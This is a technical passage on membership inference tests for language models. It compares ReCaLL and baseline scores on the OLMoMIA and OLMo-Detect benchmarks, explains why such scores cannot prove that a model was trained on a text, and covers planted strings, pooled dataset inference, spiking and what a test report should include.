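MIMIR also has a version with a stricter filter, based on shared 7-grams. AUCs are higher on this version, and ReCaLL did best on four of the five models. But removing every text with common phrases leaves non-members with unusual wording, so members and non-members differ in style again. The AUCs above 0.7 that Niu and colleagues report for loss and ReCaLL on MIMIR probably come from this version.

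### Changing only the similarity of the texts

OLMoMIA, a benchmark by Kim and colleagues, shows how ReCaLL behaves when the similarity between members and non-members changes but the model's exposure to them does not. It uses saved checkpoints of OLMo-7B, whose developers published the order of its training data. Members are texts the model saw before step 100,000, and non-members are texts that first appeared after step 400,000. The researchers tested checkpoints from steps 100,000 to 400,000, none of which had been trained on the non-members.

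Embeddings were used to sort the members into 50 clusters of texts with similar meanings, and the non-members into another 50. The easy split takes its members from one cluster and its non-members from the non-member cluster furthest from it in meaning. The hard split uses the closest pair of clusters, and the random split ignores the clusters. Two mixed splits combine a random group with a group from a single cluster. Each split has 500 members and 500 non-members.

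The table shows AUCs averaged over the four checkpoints for texts of up to 128 tokens. Both ReCaLL columns use 12 randomly chosen prefix texts.

| Split | Members | Non-members | Loss | ReCaLL, non-member prefix | ReCaLL, member prefix | EM-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | varied | varied | 0.523 | 0.500 | 0.482 | 0.509 |
| Hard | one cluster | a similar cluster | 0.515 | 0.532 | 0.505 | 0.502 |
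| Easy | one cluster | a distant cluster | 0.633 | 0.755 | 0.227 | 0.974 |
| Mix-1 | varied | one cluster | 0.490 | 0.737 | 0.480 | 0.808 |
| Mix-2 | one cluster | varied | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.287 | 0.771 |

No method, including ReCaLL and EM-MIA, did better than guessing on the random split. On the easy split, EM-MIA was almost perfect. The members in both splits entered training in the same early period, so the higher AUC comes from how the researchers selected the texts.

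The mixed splits provide the best test of the competing explanations for ReCaLL. If a non-member prefix worked by disturbing memorised text, ReCaLL should perform about equally well on Mix-1 and Mix-2, but it reached 0.737 on Mix-1 and only 0.480 on Mix-2. The scores differ because the non-members in Mix-1 resemble one another, so a prefix made from some of them makes the others easier to predict. The non-members in Mix-2 are varied, so using them as a prefix does not help predict non-members more than members.

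Member prefixes follow the same rule. They made no difference on Mix-1, where the members are varied. On Mix-2, where the members come from one cluster, the prefixes helped the model predict other members, which lowered those members' scores and reduced the AUC to 0.287. The results for texts of up to 64 tokens show the same pattern.

Kim and colleagues also expected members to become harder to detect at later checkpoints, as the model moved further from the data it saw early in training. They found no consistent difference between the checkpoints, although a score that depended on memorisation should weaken at least slightly.

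### How OLMo-Detect matches the groups

Shi and colleagues point out that most membership tests measure wording, which can differ even between texts with similar meanings. Their benchmark, OLMo-Detect (October 2026), therefore matches wording directly. It is based on OLMo 2 and covers nine domains from three stages of training: pretraining, mid-training on a smaller and more carefully chosen collection, and post-training, which turns the model into a chat assistant.

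The researchers built the non-member group for each domain first:

1. They took candidate texts from held-out data or from the part of the original source that OLMo 2's developers did not use.
2. Where the developers had kept only text above a quality threshold, the researchers chose candidates just below it. For web pages, the threshold was a classifier score of 0.01811, and the non-members averaged 0.01809.
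3. They checked every 13-gram in each candidate against the model's full training data and discarded the candidate if at least 20% of them appeared there.

A text of 500 tokens contains 488 13-grams, and the filter kept it only if at most 97 of them were in the training data. The average overlap among the texts it kept was 5.3%. No suitable arXiv papers or mathematical proofs passed the filter, so the benchmark leaves out those domains.

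The researchers then searched the training data for matching members, taking them from just above any quality threshold. They compared word frequencies using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

where p and q are the shares of each token in the two groups, and m is the average of p and q. The result is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the groups have no token in common. For domains with dates, the search also minimised

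(|μ_M − μ_N| + |σ_M − σ_N|) / σ_N

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the dates of the members (M) and non-members (N).

The search started with a random set of members and tried ten million swaps, each exchanging one chosen text for one unused text. It kept swaps that improved the match and sometimes kept one that worsened it, to avoid getting stuck on a poor solution. Both groups had to contain the same number of texts, and their total lengths had to be within 250 tokens of each other. For academic papers, the two groups' average dates ended up one day apart, in December 2022.

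A blind word-count classifier then scored an AUC between 0.48 and 0.52 in every domain. This check is necessary but not fully independent, because the search had already matched the groups' overall word frequencies, which are close to what the classifier uses. The groups could still differ in word order, layout or the spread of lengths. The spread matters especially for zlib, because its score depends on length and the benchmark matches only average length.

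### Results on matched texts

Shi and colleagues tested OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The table gives averages over the four sizes. The 95% intervals reflect uncertainty from the choice of test texts.

| Score | AUC, all stages | 95% interval | AUC, pretraining only | TPR at 5% FPR, all stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zlib | 0.68 | 0.67–0.70 | 0.59 | 28% |
| DC-PDD | 0.67 | 0.65–0.68 | 0.61 | 26% |
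| Min-K% | 0.66 | 0.64–0.67 | 0.57 | 26% |
| Loss (perplexity) | 0.65 | 0.64–0.67 | 0.56 | 25% |
| CAMIA | 0.65 | 0.64–0.67 | 0.54 | 24% |
| EM-MIA | 0.57 | 0.56–0.58 | 0.58 | 13% |
| Min-K%++ | 0.56 | 0.54–0.57 | 0.51 | 12% |
| ReCaLL | 0.46 | 0.45–0.47 | 0.53 | 8% |

The order is almost the reverse of the one on WikiMIA, where EM-MIA did best, followed by ReCaLL and Min-K%++. On OLMo-Detect, simple scores from 2020 and earlier did as well as any newer method. On pretraining text alone, none of the methods in the table had an AUC above 0.61.

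ReCaLL's average of 0.46 combines two different kinds of result:

| Domain | ReCaLL | Loss | zlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Academic papers | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Code | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Stack Exchange | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Chat and instruction data | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Preference data | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
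| GSM8K problems | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Mathematics prompts for reinforcement learning | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

In the first seven domains, ReCaLL and loss both average 0.56, and zlib averages 0.59. In the last two, the baselines separate the groups well, while ReCaLL ranks them in the wrong order. These two domains make up 28% of the overall average because it weights the three stages equally and mid-training has only two domains. On ordinary prose, ReCaLL should therefore perform about as well as loss rather than rank texts backwards.

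Individual entries in the table are less certain than the overall averages. For web pages, there are 134 members and 134 non-members, so the AUC of a score that cannot tell them apart has a standard error of about 0.035. Averaging over four models does not reduce this error much, because the models are tested on mostly the same texts.

EM-MIA had one unexpectedly good result, an average AUC of 0.69 on academic papers, where no other method exceeded 0.55. Part of the reason may be that Shi and colleagues report the best of its four base scores for each set of texts. EM-MIA sometimes ranks texts in reverse, so choosing the best version can replace an AUC of 0.3 with one of 0.7. That choice doesn't explain why the scores separate members from non-members at all, which could be due to a difference between the texts that the blind classifier missed.

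### Removing the match

Shi and colleagues also made a mismatched version of the benchmark. They kept the non-members and replaced the matched members with random texts from the same part of the training data, keeping the number of texts and total length the same. They left out the GSM8K and reinforcement-learning domains, where random members were no less similar to the non-members. The AUC changed as follows in the other seven, with an asterisk marking statistically significant changes:

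| Domain | ReCaLL | Loss | zlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | +0.06* | +0.06* | +0.01 |
| Academic papers | +0.24* | +0.22* | −0.20* |
| Code | +0.13* | +0.04* | +0.25* |
| Mathematical web pages | +0.04* | +0.29* | −0.31* |
| Stack Exchange | +0.01 | −0.06* | +0.05* |
| Chat and instruction data | +0.02 | −0.08* | −0.01 |
| Preference data | +0.01 | −0.01 | +0.01 |

All four of ReCaLL's significant changes are increases. Loss and zlib changed in both directions, and sometimes one rose while the other fell on the same texts. A mismatch does not inflate every score, so a high AUC for one method and a low AUC for another on the same mismatched texts are weak evidence of which method detects memorisation better.

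The academic papers come closest to isolating WikiMIA's flaw, the difference in date between members and non-members. The replacement members were on average almost nine years older than the non-members, while the difference in word frequencies increased only from 0.10 to 0.13. ReCaLL's AUC rose from 0.52 with the original members to about 0.76 with the replacements, even though the model had trained on both sets. Some of the increase could still come from memorisation, because older papers may have left more traces in the training data through quotations and citations. The rest comes from date or something that changes with it.

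Part of that increase may also come from loss, which rose by almost as much and enters the ReCaLL score through its denominator. But ReCaLL gained much more than loss on code and much less on mathematical web pages. The prefix must therefore contribute to the effect of a mismatch separately from loss.

### Why ReCaLL reverses on GSM8K

Shi and colleagues attribute ReCaLL's AUC of 0.10 on GSM8K to a prefix that served as worked examples and helped the model predict members. But members do not have to benefit more than non-members for the ranking to reverse. In this invented example, the prefix raises the LL of both texts by the same amount:

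| Text | LL alone | LL after the prefix | Rise | ReCaLL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member | −0.20 | −0.14 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| Non-member | −0.60 | −0.54 | 0.06 | 0.90 |

The non-member scores higher only because its LL started further from zero. If a prefix lowers every text's LL by the same amount, the ratio ranks the texts as loss does, and if it raises every LL by the same amount, the ratio reverses that order. An unrelated prefix and a helpful one can therefore rank the same texts in opposite orders, even if neither affects members differently from non-members.

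This accounts for most of the result on GSM8K. An exact reversal of the loss ranking would have an AUC of one minus the AUC for loss:

| OLMo 2 model | Loss | One minus loss | ReCaLL | Shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 10 |
| 7B | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 |
| 13B | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 7 |
| 32B | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 12 |

Only the 7B model departs far from this in the direction the researchers' explanation predicts. Its AUC of 0.05 would become 0.95 with the sign reversed, well above the 0.85 for loss. For this model, the prefix probably did raise the LL of members more than that of non-members. Recording the change in LL as a difference as well as a ratio would show how much more.

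CoDeC counts only whether context raises or lowers the log-likelihood (LL) of a text, so it is unaffected by ReCaLL's division by the LL without context. CoDeC assumes that context tends to lower the LL of text the model has seen, but its results on GSM8K conflict with this. With the 13B version of OLMo 2, context raised the LL of most of the training problems. With the 7B version, context lowered the LL of a larger share of the unseen test problems than of the training problems. ReCaLL's reversal on the 7B model agrees with this result, although the two tests used different numbers of context items and may have used different versions of the model.

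One possible reason is that familiar context helps a model recall memorised text. Cooper and colleagues extracted far more of *Beloved* when they gave the model a longer opening. Several problems in the GSM8K format might similarly prompt a model to reproduce the GSM8K problems it has memorised. Checking this would require comparing a prefix of GSM8K problems with a prefix of other mathematics problems in a different format.

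The reversal on the reinforcement-learning prompts has a more mechanical cause. Each GSM8K text in that domain begins with the same eight worked examples, so the prefix contains a copy of the target's opening. Suppose this opening contributes −100 to the target's summed log-probability without a prefix and almost nothing after one, while the new problem contributes −60 for a member and −120 for a non-member, with or without the prefix. The scores are then 60/160 = 0.38 for the member and 120/220 = 0.55 for the non-member, so copying the opening reverses the ranking. The AUC on these texts was 0.09.

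### Short context windows and chat models

In the OLMo-Detect experiments, Shi and colleagues limited the input to 1,024 tokens for all methods that do not generate text, which makes ReCaLL's results harder to interpret. The average web page in the benchmark has about 1,450 tokens and exceeds the limit even without a prefix. The average academic paper has about 810 tokens, which leaves room for only about a quarter of another paper as a prefix.

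If the code for OLMo-Detect keeps only as many prefix texts as fit in the context window, as the original ReCaLL code does, many of the longer texts had no prefix. For those texts, LL(x | P) equals LL(x), so every score is 1 and the AUC moves towards 0.5. If the code cuts the texts instead, the model receives only part of the prefix or target. In either case, the near-chance results on web pages and academic papers are weak evidence against ReCaLL with a full prefix.

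The limit does not explain the reversal on GSM8K. Problems average 209 tokens, so the 7B model received about 840 tokens with three shots, and its AUC was still 0.05. The shot counts chosen for the other three models would have required about 1,700 to 2,700 tokens.

All four models were also instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow instructions, whereas ReCaLL's original tests used base models, which had only been pretrained. Chat training changes what a model predicts after a passage of plain text, and OLMo 2's reinforcement learning included GSM8K problems that followed eight worked examples. ReCaLL's input has a similar format, so this training may have made the models unusually good at using such a prefix.

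Shi and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on OLMo 3 and on three models from other families and got similar results, but they tested only the five best methods, which do not include ReCaLL. The reversal may therefore be specific to OLMo 2, to chat models or to GSM8K.

### Which explanation the evidence favours

Similarity between the prefix and the target best explains most of ReCaLL's success on WikiMIA. It correctly predicts that a non-member prefix works on Mix-1 but not on Mix-2, and that a member prefix gives the opposite of the intended result on Mix-2. It also fits the rise in AUC when only older academic papers served as members. OLMoMIA provides the strongest of this evidence because its texts are short enough for all 12 shots to fit in the model's context window.

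The idea that unseen context disturbs memorised text has much less support. If it were right, prefix scores should clearly beat loss on matched texts, but their lead on MIMIR was at most 0.016. That comparison cannot rule out a small disturbance, because loss barely beat guessing there, and the prefix has little to disturb in weakly memorised text. GSM8K is a better test because the baselines clearly separated its members from non-members, and there the prefix reversed the ranking.

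The comparison with fine-tuning doesn't fit GSM8K well either. If context acted like a short round of training, predictions should have improved most on unseen problems, because the model had more left to learn about them. In the CoDeC results for the 7B model, most unseen problems became harder to predict.

Some results still suggest that ReCaLL can detect membership. On real user conversations from OLMo 2's instruction data, it had an average AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for loss and 0.53 for the blind classifier. But Min-K%++ did slightly better, at 0.78, and the average conversation is more than twice as long as the 1,024-token limit. GPT-4o's imitations of mixed WikiMIA texts also made much better prefixes than the originals, which is hard to explain by dates alone unless GPT-4o wrote about more recent events.

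It is also unclear whether a prefix disturbs ordinary prose that a model has memorised well. Most matched prose in these benchmarks is memorised too weakly to test this, and GSM8K is a special case because of its rigid format. Settling the question would require a base model with public training data, prose that appeared many times in that data, and matched non-members. The prefix would have to fit in the context window and resemble members and non-members equally, and researchers would have to report the change in LL separately for each group.

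## Setting a threshold and stating what a result shows

The right threshold for a membership score varies between models and kinds of text. The tester should therefore use texts already known to be in or out of the training data to set the threshold and to choose the direction of the score, the prefix and the number of shots.

### Fixing the test in advance

1. Collect members and non-members of the same kind as the targets, and split them at random into two sets.
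2. Use the first set to choose the prefix, the number of shots and the direction of the score.
3. Use the non-members in the second set to fix the threshold, and the members in that set to measure the TPR.
4. Score the targets once with these settings, and report the result whatever it is.

If the tester flags every target that scores above the k-th highest of n known non-members, the chance of flagging a new non-member from the same source is, on average,

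k / (n + 1)

An FPR of 5% therefore requires at least 19 non-members, with the threshold set at their highest score, and an FPR of 1% requires at least 99. The minimum of 30 texts suggested for choosing a prefix is too few for either rate, because using seven texts in each of two prefixes leaves 16, which can support an FPR no lower than 1/17, or 5.9%.

A small set also makes the actual false-positive rate unpredictable. With 19 non-members, there is a 14% chance that the rate exceeds 10%. With 99 non-members and the threshold at the fifth-highest score, the average rate is still 5%, but the chance of exceeding 10% falls to about 2.5%.

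A score that ranks members above non-members can still classify them badly if the threshold is misplaced. *Self-Comparison for Dataset-Level Membership Inference in Large (Vision-)Language Models* (2024) found that dataset versions of common baselines often had an F1 score of exactly 0, 0.667 or 1. F1 combines the share of members that a test flags with the share of flagged items that are members. When half the datasets are members, a test that flags every dataset gets 0.667 and a test that flags none gets 0, so scores of 0 and 0.667 are typical of a threshold that puts every dataset on the same side.

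### When no labelled texts exist

New or recent non-members, like those used for a prefix, are enough to set a threshold, but they cannot be used to estimate the true positive rate or confirm that members score higher. Probable members from a widely used source such as Wikipedia allow a rough check of whether members score higher.

Settings chosen on one kind of text may not work on another. The direction of ReCaLL's score reversed on school mathematics problems, and Shi and colleagues found that tests trained on labelled examples were less accurate in new domains. The best of these tests had an AUC of 0.68 when trained on the same domain as the test texts, and 0.61 when trained on the other eight domains. The AUC of a second test fell from 0.55 to 0.49.

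As with CoDeC, an older model can serve as a control. If a model released before the targets were written ranks them in much the same order as the suspect model, the order probably reflects properties of the texts rather than memorisation. Without any of these controls, the tester should report only a ranking and use it to decide which texts to examine by other means.

### How many flagged texts are members

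Suppose a tester checks 1,000 texts, 100 of which are members, at an FPR of 5%. The test wrongly flags 45 of the 900 non-members, however many members it catches:

| TPR at 5% FPR | Where a rate like this occurred | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flagged texts that are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | ReCaLL on WikiMIA | 45 | 45 | 50% |
| 28% | zlib on OLMo-Detect | 28 | 45 | 38% |
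| 10% | invented example | 10 | 45 | 18% |
| 8% | ReCaLL on OLMo-Detect | 8 | 45 | 15% |

The same calculation is easier in odds:

odds of membership after a flag = odds before the test × TPR / FPR

With a TPR of 45%, the ratio is 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds. If half the texts were members, 90% of the flagged texts would be members, but if only one in 100 were, 8% would be. The tester rarely knows the share of members beforehand, so a report should give this percentage for several plausible shares.

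The error rates are uncertain too. If a test flags 5 of 100 known non-members, the 95% interval for its FPR is 1.6% to 11.3%. Across that interval, the share of flagged texts that are members in the first row of the table ranges from 31% to 75%.

A tester who needs only the number of members can estimate their share from the number of flags:

share of members = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

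In the first row, 90 flags give an estimate of (0.09 − 0.05) / (0.45 − 0.05), or 10%, with a margin of about 4 percentage points even if the true and false positive rates are known exactly. With a TPR of 10%, the 55 flags also give an estimate of 10%, but the margin is 28 points, which is too wide for the estimate to be useful.

### Why a membership score does not prove training

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, consider an author who wants to convince a judge that a developer trained a model on a particular text. The author has to show that the test would be unlikely to flag the text if the model had not trained on it. This probability is the FPR for that one text, meaning the share of repeated training runs without the text in which the test would still flag it. Nobody outside the developer can measure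 it, because they don't know the rest of the training data and could not afford to retrain the model.

The FPR in the previous calculations is an average over many texts on one model. It can differ greatly from the FPR for a single text across models that never trained on it. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, such models give one text a loss of 0 half the time and 1 otherwise, while every other unseen text has a loss of 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 appears to have an FPR of zero on the other texts, but its FPR for this text is 50%. Easy text causes the same problem in practice. A loss threshold that flags only 5% of non-members overall might flag a stock phrase on nearly every model.

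Ranking the text among others removes this difficulty, provided that the author originally drew it at random from the same pool as the comparison texts. Zhang and colleagues argue that the usual sources of comparison texts do not meet this condition:

- Texts written after the model's cutoff differ from the suspect text in date.
- Texts from just after the cutoff can closely match texts from just before it, as with arXiv papers from the months on either side. But this says nothing about older texts. The developer may also have downloaded arXiv long before the stated cutoff, or added newer data after it.
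- An author's unpublished drafts are usually less polished than the final version, and publication affects what other people write.

Zhang and colleagues isolate the effect of publication by imagining that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A developer who removed every passage of the novels from the training data would still train on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. The model would then assign a higher probability to the published text than to the Leo Osborne version, even though it had not trained on the book.

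Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that tests often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. In their courtroom scenario, the accused developer discredits the auditor by demonstrating these errors. They conclude that the tests can identify a group of similar texts that the model has memorised, but cannot reliably identify which of them it trained on.

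The argument rules out a trustworthy error rate for an arbitrary text that is already public. Zhang and colleagues still accept the scores in laboratory studies, where researchers control the training data, and as a filter to select passages for a more demanding check. However, good results on Pythia do not establish the error rate on a commercial model.

### Planted strings, withheld texts and extraction

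An author who plans ahead can create the missing randomness. Suppose a publisher generates 1,000 random strings, draws one, hides it in the code of a web page and keeps the other 999 private. After the model's release, the publisher scores all 1,000 strings. If the published string is among the k highest of N, then

FPR ≤ k / N

If a string is drawn at random from 1,000 candidates, counting a place in the top ten as a detection gives an FPR of at most 1%. In general, if the choice of string did not influence the model, at most k of the N candidates can rank in the top k, so the probability of drawing one of them is at most k/N. The bound holds for loss, ReCaLL or any other score that the tester fixes beforehand. A nine-digit identifier has a billion possible values, and the tester can estimate the rank from a random sample of them.

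The string must be meaningless and inconspicuous, so that nobody quotes it or writes about it. The method can't help with text already published without one. The developer's filters might also remove the string, and a single copy may leave too little trace to detect.

A benchmark's makers can use the same principle by writing more questions than they need, publishing a random half and withholding the rest. At publication, the two halves differ only by chance, so a clear difference in scores shows that the published questions, or material derived from them, entered the training data. In an existing benchmark, the questions may already be in random order. Oren and colleagues used this to prove contamination, since a model that was not trained on the file should not systematically assign a higher likelihood to the published order than to a shuffled one.

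Watermarking hides the random choice in the wording. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the author's software makes green words slightly more likely. A model trained on enough of this text also tends to produce more green words, which a tester with the key can detect by counting them. According to Zhang and colleagues, detection can work when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked.

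Verbatim extraction needs no preparation. Zhang and colleagues treat it as another ranking test, in which the false positive rate is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. For a long and unpredictable passage, this rate is close to zero. The estimate assumes that the continuations were about equally likely beforehand, so it does not hold for the formulaic or widely quoted passages that cause false matches.

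### What much stronger tests achieve

Researchers who train their own models can measure what happens with and without a text. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, the later version of the study that found AUCs below 0.7 in practical settings, trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models on web text. Their test, LiRA, has three steps:

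1. Train reference models on random halves of a large pool, so that about half the models have trained on any given text.
2. For each text, fit one distribution to its losses under the models that trained on it and another to its losses under the rest.
3. Divide the probability density of the target model's loss under the first distribution by its density under the second. A high ratio suggests a member.

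With 128 reference models, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 across six target models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each trained for one pass on the amount of text that a standard scaling rule gives for its size. More reference models would hardly have helped, since the last doubling in a separate test improved the AUC by only 0.2%. Repeated training made a larger difference, with a 44-million-parameter model reaching 0.744 after two passes over half its data, compared with 0.620 after one pass over all of it.

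*(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* argues that the study did not faithfully implement RMIA, a competing test, and reports that RMIA does better than LiRA when there are few reference models. The two tests perform about equally when there are many, so the dispute hardly affects the upper limit suggested by LiRA's results.

Hayes and colleagues also checked whether LiRA's decisions on individual texts stayed the same across training runs. They trained 127 models on the same 500,000 or so texts, varying only the random seed that set the order of the data, and ran LiRA on each. The AUC hardly changed, at 0.752 with a standard deviation of 0.007. At an FPR of 2%, however, the decisions on 18.4% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. For 39.8% of members, LiRA's decisions on two randomly chosen models differed at least 40% of the time, so between 28% and 72% of the models led to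 a "member" verdict.

Some correct identifications were therefore due to chance. Even at an FPR of 0.1%, about 15% of the members that LiRA correctly identified on a given model had coin-flip decisions. One likely reason is that models partly forget texts from early in training, so a text can be detectable in one run but not in another.

Decisions about non-members were much more stable. At an FPR of 2%, only 0.03% of non-members had coin-flip decisions. Texts like the one in Zhang and colleagues' example seem to have been rare here. But LiRA protects against such texts by comparing each text with its own reference losses, and a test that uses one loss threshold for every text lacks that protection.

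### Pooling many texts

Pooling works because chance errors partly cancel out, leaving the effect that the texts share. The table shows the p-value to expect when comparing suspect texts with the same number of unseen ones. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model had trained on neither set. The calculation assumes that the texts are independent and that scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both sets.

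| AUC for single texts | 100 texts in each set | 1,000 texts in each set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.00004 |
| 0.60 | 0.006 | below 10⁻¹⁴ |

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, turn this into a procedure for settling a dispute:

1. The author supplies a suspect set and a private held-out set from the same source, and an arbiter splits each into parts A and B.
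2. The arbiter computes 52 membership scores for the texts in both A parts, and fits a linear model that separates suspect texts from held-out ones.
3. The arbiter applies the linear model to the B parts and uses a t-test to compare the two averages.

The split keeps chance differences in the A parts from counting as evidence. Combining scores also helps because the most useful scores vary by type of text. With 1,000 texts from each set, the method distinguished the training and held-out portions of all 20 subsets of the Pile on Pythia 12B, with p-values below 0.1. For more than half of the subsets, about 100 texts were enough.

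Maini and colleagues' cutoff of 0.1 is stricter than it sounds because it applies to a combined p-value. They repeat the split ten times and combine the p-values as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀), so ten values of 0.01 combine to 0.096. The same formula pushes clean datasets towards 1, since ten values of 0.5 combine to 0.999. They report values above 0.5 whenever they compared two unseen sets, but because the formula raises the combined value, this is weaker evidence against false positives than it appears.

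Pooling magnifies a difference in style or date as much as an effect of training. Maini and colleagues replaced the members in WikiMIA with Wikipedia texts from the Pile's held-out portion, which Pythia had not trained on. Min-K% still separated these held-out texts from the articles written after 2023, with an AUC of 0.7. A pooled test on a thousand such texts would give overwhelming evidence for the false conclusion that Pythia had trained on them.

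The held-out set must therefore match the suspect set and must never have been accessible to anyone else. Maini and colleagues suggest using an author's earlier drafts, but these are open to Zhang and colleagues' objections. Randomly withheld questions are much better. Even with matched sets, the method sometimes errs, as it did in the comparison with CoDeC.

### Models with randomly inserted texts

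Testers can now try a method on models whose developers chose the members at random. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text plus book passages, Wikipedia articles, biographies and benchmark questions, each inserted between 0 and 256 times. The team chose the number of copies at random, so the texts with zero copies are matched non-members. The models, data and training code are public.

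These models provide much of what is needed to test whether a prefix lowers the LL of memorised prose. A tester could build a ReCaLL prefix from passages with zero copies and check whether the fall in LL grows with the number of copies of the target. The same test should then be run on the standard model, which trained on none of the inserted texts. If the score also separates the groups on that model, something other than membership is responsible.

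Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, measured several baselines on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. These are the AUCs for MMLU questions:

| Score | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.532 | 0.720 | 1.000 |
| zlib | 0.539 | 0.679 | 0.995 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.563 | 0.789 | 1.000 |
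| Standard model as reference | 0.529 | 0.741 | 0.974 |

A single copy was almost undetectable, even with a reference model that differed only in not having trained on the inserted texts. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a text did not appear once. When Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. The same number of copies also left a weaker trace when the training data had 500 billion tokens than when it had 100 billion.

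The 2026 paper proposes that developers insert some benchmark questions into their own training data at random, which it calls spiking. The known insertions make it possible to convert a membership score s into a probability:

P(member) = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

Fitting a and b took only about ten spiked examples, spread across different numbers of copies. The resulting probability depends on the share of members among those examples, so a tester needs to adjust it if members are rarer among the targets.

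The main purpose is to correct inflated benchmark results by giving less weight to questions the model has probably memorised. On heavily contaminated MMLU samples, the typical error in the model's estimated accuracy was 13.1 points without correction and 5.5 points after correction using Min-K% calibrated on spiked Wikipedia passages, so calibration on one kind of text can work on another.

Spiking would also give auditors randomly chosen members and non-members for the model under test, which Pythia and Hubble cannot do. But it requires the developer's cooperation. Wei, Li and colleagues also studied only exact copies, so paraphrased questions may produce different scores.

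### What to report

A report on a membership test should include:

- the exact model version, and whether the tester had probability access or text-only access
- where the prefix texts came from, how the tester knows they are non-members, and the number and order of the shots
- loss, zlib and Min-K% on the same texts, with the settings of every score and the data used to choose them
- the AUC of a blind classifier on the labelled texts
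- the TPR at an FPR of 1% or 5%, the number of non-members behind the threshold, and the AUC
- a 95% interval for each rate, calculated from independent texts
- for flagged texts, the expected share of members under several assumptions about how common members are
- a conclusion limited to the texts, model and comparison that the tester used

The conclusion for an invented test on 200 members and 200 non-members might read: "On forum posts from the same month, ReCaLL had an AUC of 0.62 (95% interval 0.57 to 0.67), compared with 0.60 for loss and 0.51 for a blind classifier. At an FPR of 5%, it identified 12% of members, which is too few to support a claim about any single post."
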